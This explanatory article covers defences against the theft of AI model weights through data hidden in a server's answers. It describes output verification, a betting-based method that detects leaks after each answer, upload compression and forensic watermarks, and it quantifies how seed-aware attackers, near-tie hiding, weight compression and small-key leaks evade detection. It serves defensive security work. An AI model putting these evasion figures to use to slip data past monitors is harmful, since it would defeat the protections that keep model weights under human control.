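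The first tests of this defence against weight theft, published in November 2025, covered four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, verification limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. That figure is the most any thief could send without using tokens that the check rejects, so a real attack would probably be even slower.

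The check sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, and the false-positive rate for that result, under 0.01%, covers only honest tokens marked as dangerous. The reported settings allowed up to 0.5% of tokens to count as suspicious. The false-positive rate is also per token, so at 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token marked as dangerous.

The ceiling also depends on the intruder being unable to change the log, choose the seeds, predict which answers the company will check, or take over the trusted machine. The check does not cover other ways to get the weights out, such as hiding a message in the timing of answers or copying them from a backup.

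### A 1 TB model and 1 TB of answers a day

Suppose the example company's model takes up 1 TB and its server sends out 1 TB of answers a day. The thief can read all of these answers, and each day the company has a 2% chance of noticing the theft.

| Situation | Days needed | Thief's chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1 | 98% |
| Verification limits the leak to 0.5% | 200 | 2% |
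| The same, with weights compressed 7 times | 29 | 56% |
| The same, with weights compressed 16 times | 12.5 | 78% |

Verification alone lowers the thief's chance of success from near certainty to 2%, but 16-fold compression raises it to 78%. To bring it back down to 2%, the company would have to raise its daily chance of detection from 2% to about 27%, or cut the leak from 0.5% to about 0.03%.

The example favors the thief in two ways. Customers would notice if raw model weights replaced a whole day's answers, so the one-day figure is a theoretical minimum. A thief would also struggle to read every answer. If the thief's accounts receive 10% of the traffic, the time in the last row rises to 125 days and the chance of escape falls to 8%. But the example also assumes a 2% daily chance of detection, which a company with poor monitoring might not reach.

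### Testing after every answer

A company could test its traffic more often to raise the daily chance of detection, but repeated tests produce more false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. With this method, a company can check the result after every answer, for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below 1%.

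Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat detection as a series of bets that the server is leaking. The bettor starts with $1, can't go into debt, and sounds the alarm if the total reaches $200. The bets are fair or unfavourable when the server is honest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring runs.

Each bet is on whether the next answer will contain a wrong token at a position where the top two totals were at least a certain distance apart. After the answer, the method multiplies the running total by

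1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a token and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious, slightly high estimate of how often an honest server's answers contain one, and *λ* is the bet size, which the method sets using only earlier answers.

Suppose *q* is 20% and *λ* is 2.5. The total triples when such a token appears and halves when it doesn't. On an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If a leak raises the rate to 60%, the total typically grows by about 47% per answer and passes 200 after about 14 answers. The real method makes seven bets at once, each with a different minimum distance, and averages their totals.

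Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models. For each test, they drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from a fixed set. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the method detected the leak in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

When tested with a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, the 2025 check missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed and gave false alarms in at least 98% of honest sequences. That many false alarms is unsurprising, because 250 answers contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag 5 to 11 of them. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 check, which lets each company decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm.

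### Slow leaks and small secrets

An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can choose to hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied and rounding errors are common. The table shows some results for such attackers.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Leaks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
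| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their honest answers contained more wrong tokens, including some that were not near ties, which gave the attacker more room to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

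Such slow leaks may hinder the theft of a whole model, but compression weakens this protection. A leak of 0.030 bits per token is about 0.18% of the 17-bit maximum. At that rate, the thief in the example would need about 560 days to extract the full weights, but only 35 if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

A small secret could get out much faster. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens to leak, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights could open it with the key alone. A company should keep such keys off the servers that answer customers.

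It should also keep the seed away from the software that chooses the tokens, for example by running the random selection on a separate machine. The tests don't show exactly how much this would help, because the attackers without the seed were also leaking data several times faster. Another precaution is to stop sending customers the model's probabilities for alternative tokens. The accomplices in these tests needed those probabilities to decode the message, though a slower attack could work without them.

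More data from honest servers would probably make the method more sensitive. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the normal rates from only 125 answers per model. An event that never occurred in those answers still gets a cautious estimate of 5.6%, so a leak has to push the rate above 5.6% to count as evidence. With 12,500 answers, that estimate would be about 0.06%.

Those answers have to come from a server known to be clean, or the method will treat an existing leak as normal. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of customers' questions stay the same. A company that updates its product every few weeks would have to measure the normal rates again each time.

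### Smaller answers and marked copies

A company can lower its upload limit without cutting off customers by compressing answers before they leave the protected server. A machine outside, running a smaller and less secret model, can then restore them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites its answers more briefly and the result is then compressed to about 3% of the original size. In the example, the company could then lower its daily upload cap from 1 TB to about 30 GB. Even if an intruder disabled verification, getting the full weights out would take about a month, or only two days if they were compressed to a sixteenth of their size.

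Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the server sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer. Only ten bits have to leave the server. The method corrected 7% to 72% of the answers, depending on the test, on problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had solved. But much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On a set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% with the large model's help. On a harder maths competition, it did better without help. The method is therefore far from replacing ordinary answers.

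If the weights get out, a forensic watermark could show where they came from. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model, which together encoded when and where the company had made that copy. If every server holds a differently marked copy, investigators can work out which server the stolen weights came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

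The mark was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. But repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model took a billion tokens, over 800 times as many, and Brown and colleagues did not test whether the mark would survive that much training or a deliberate attempt to remove it. Investigators also need access to the stolen weights to read the mark. They could get it if a criminal put the model up for download, but probably not if an intelligence service ran it in secret.
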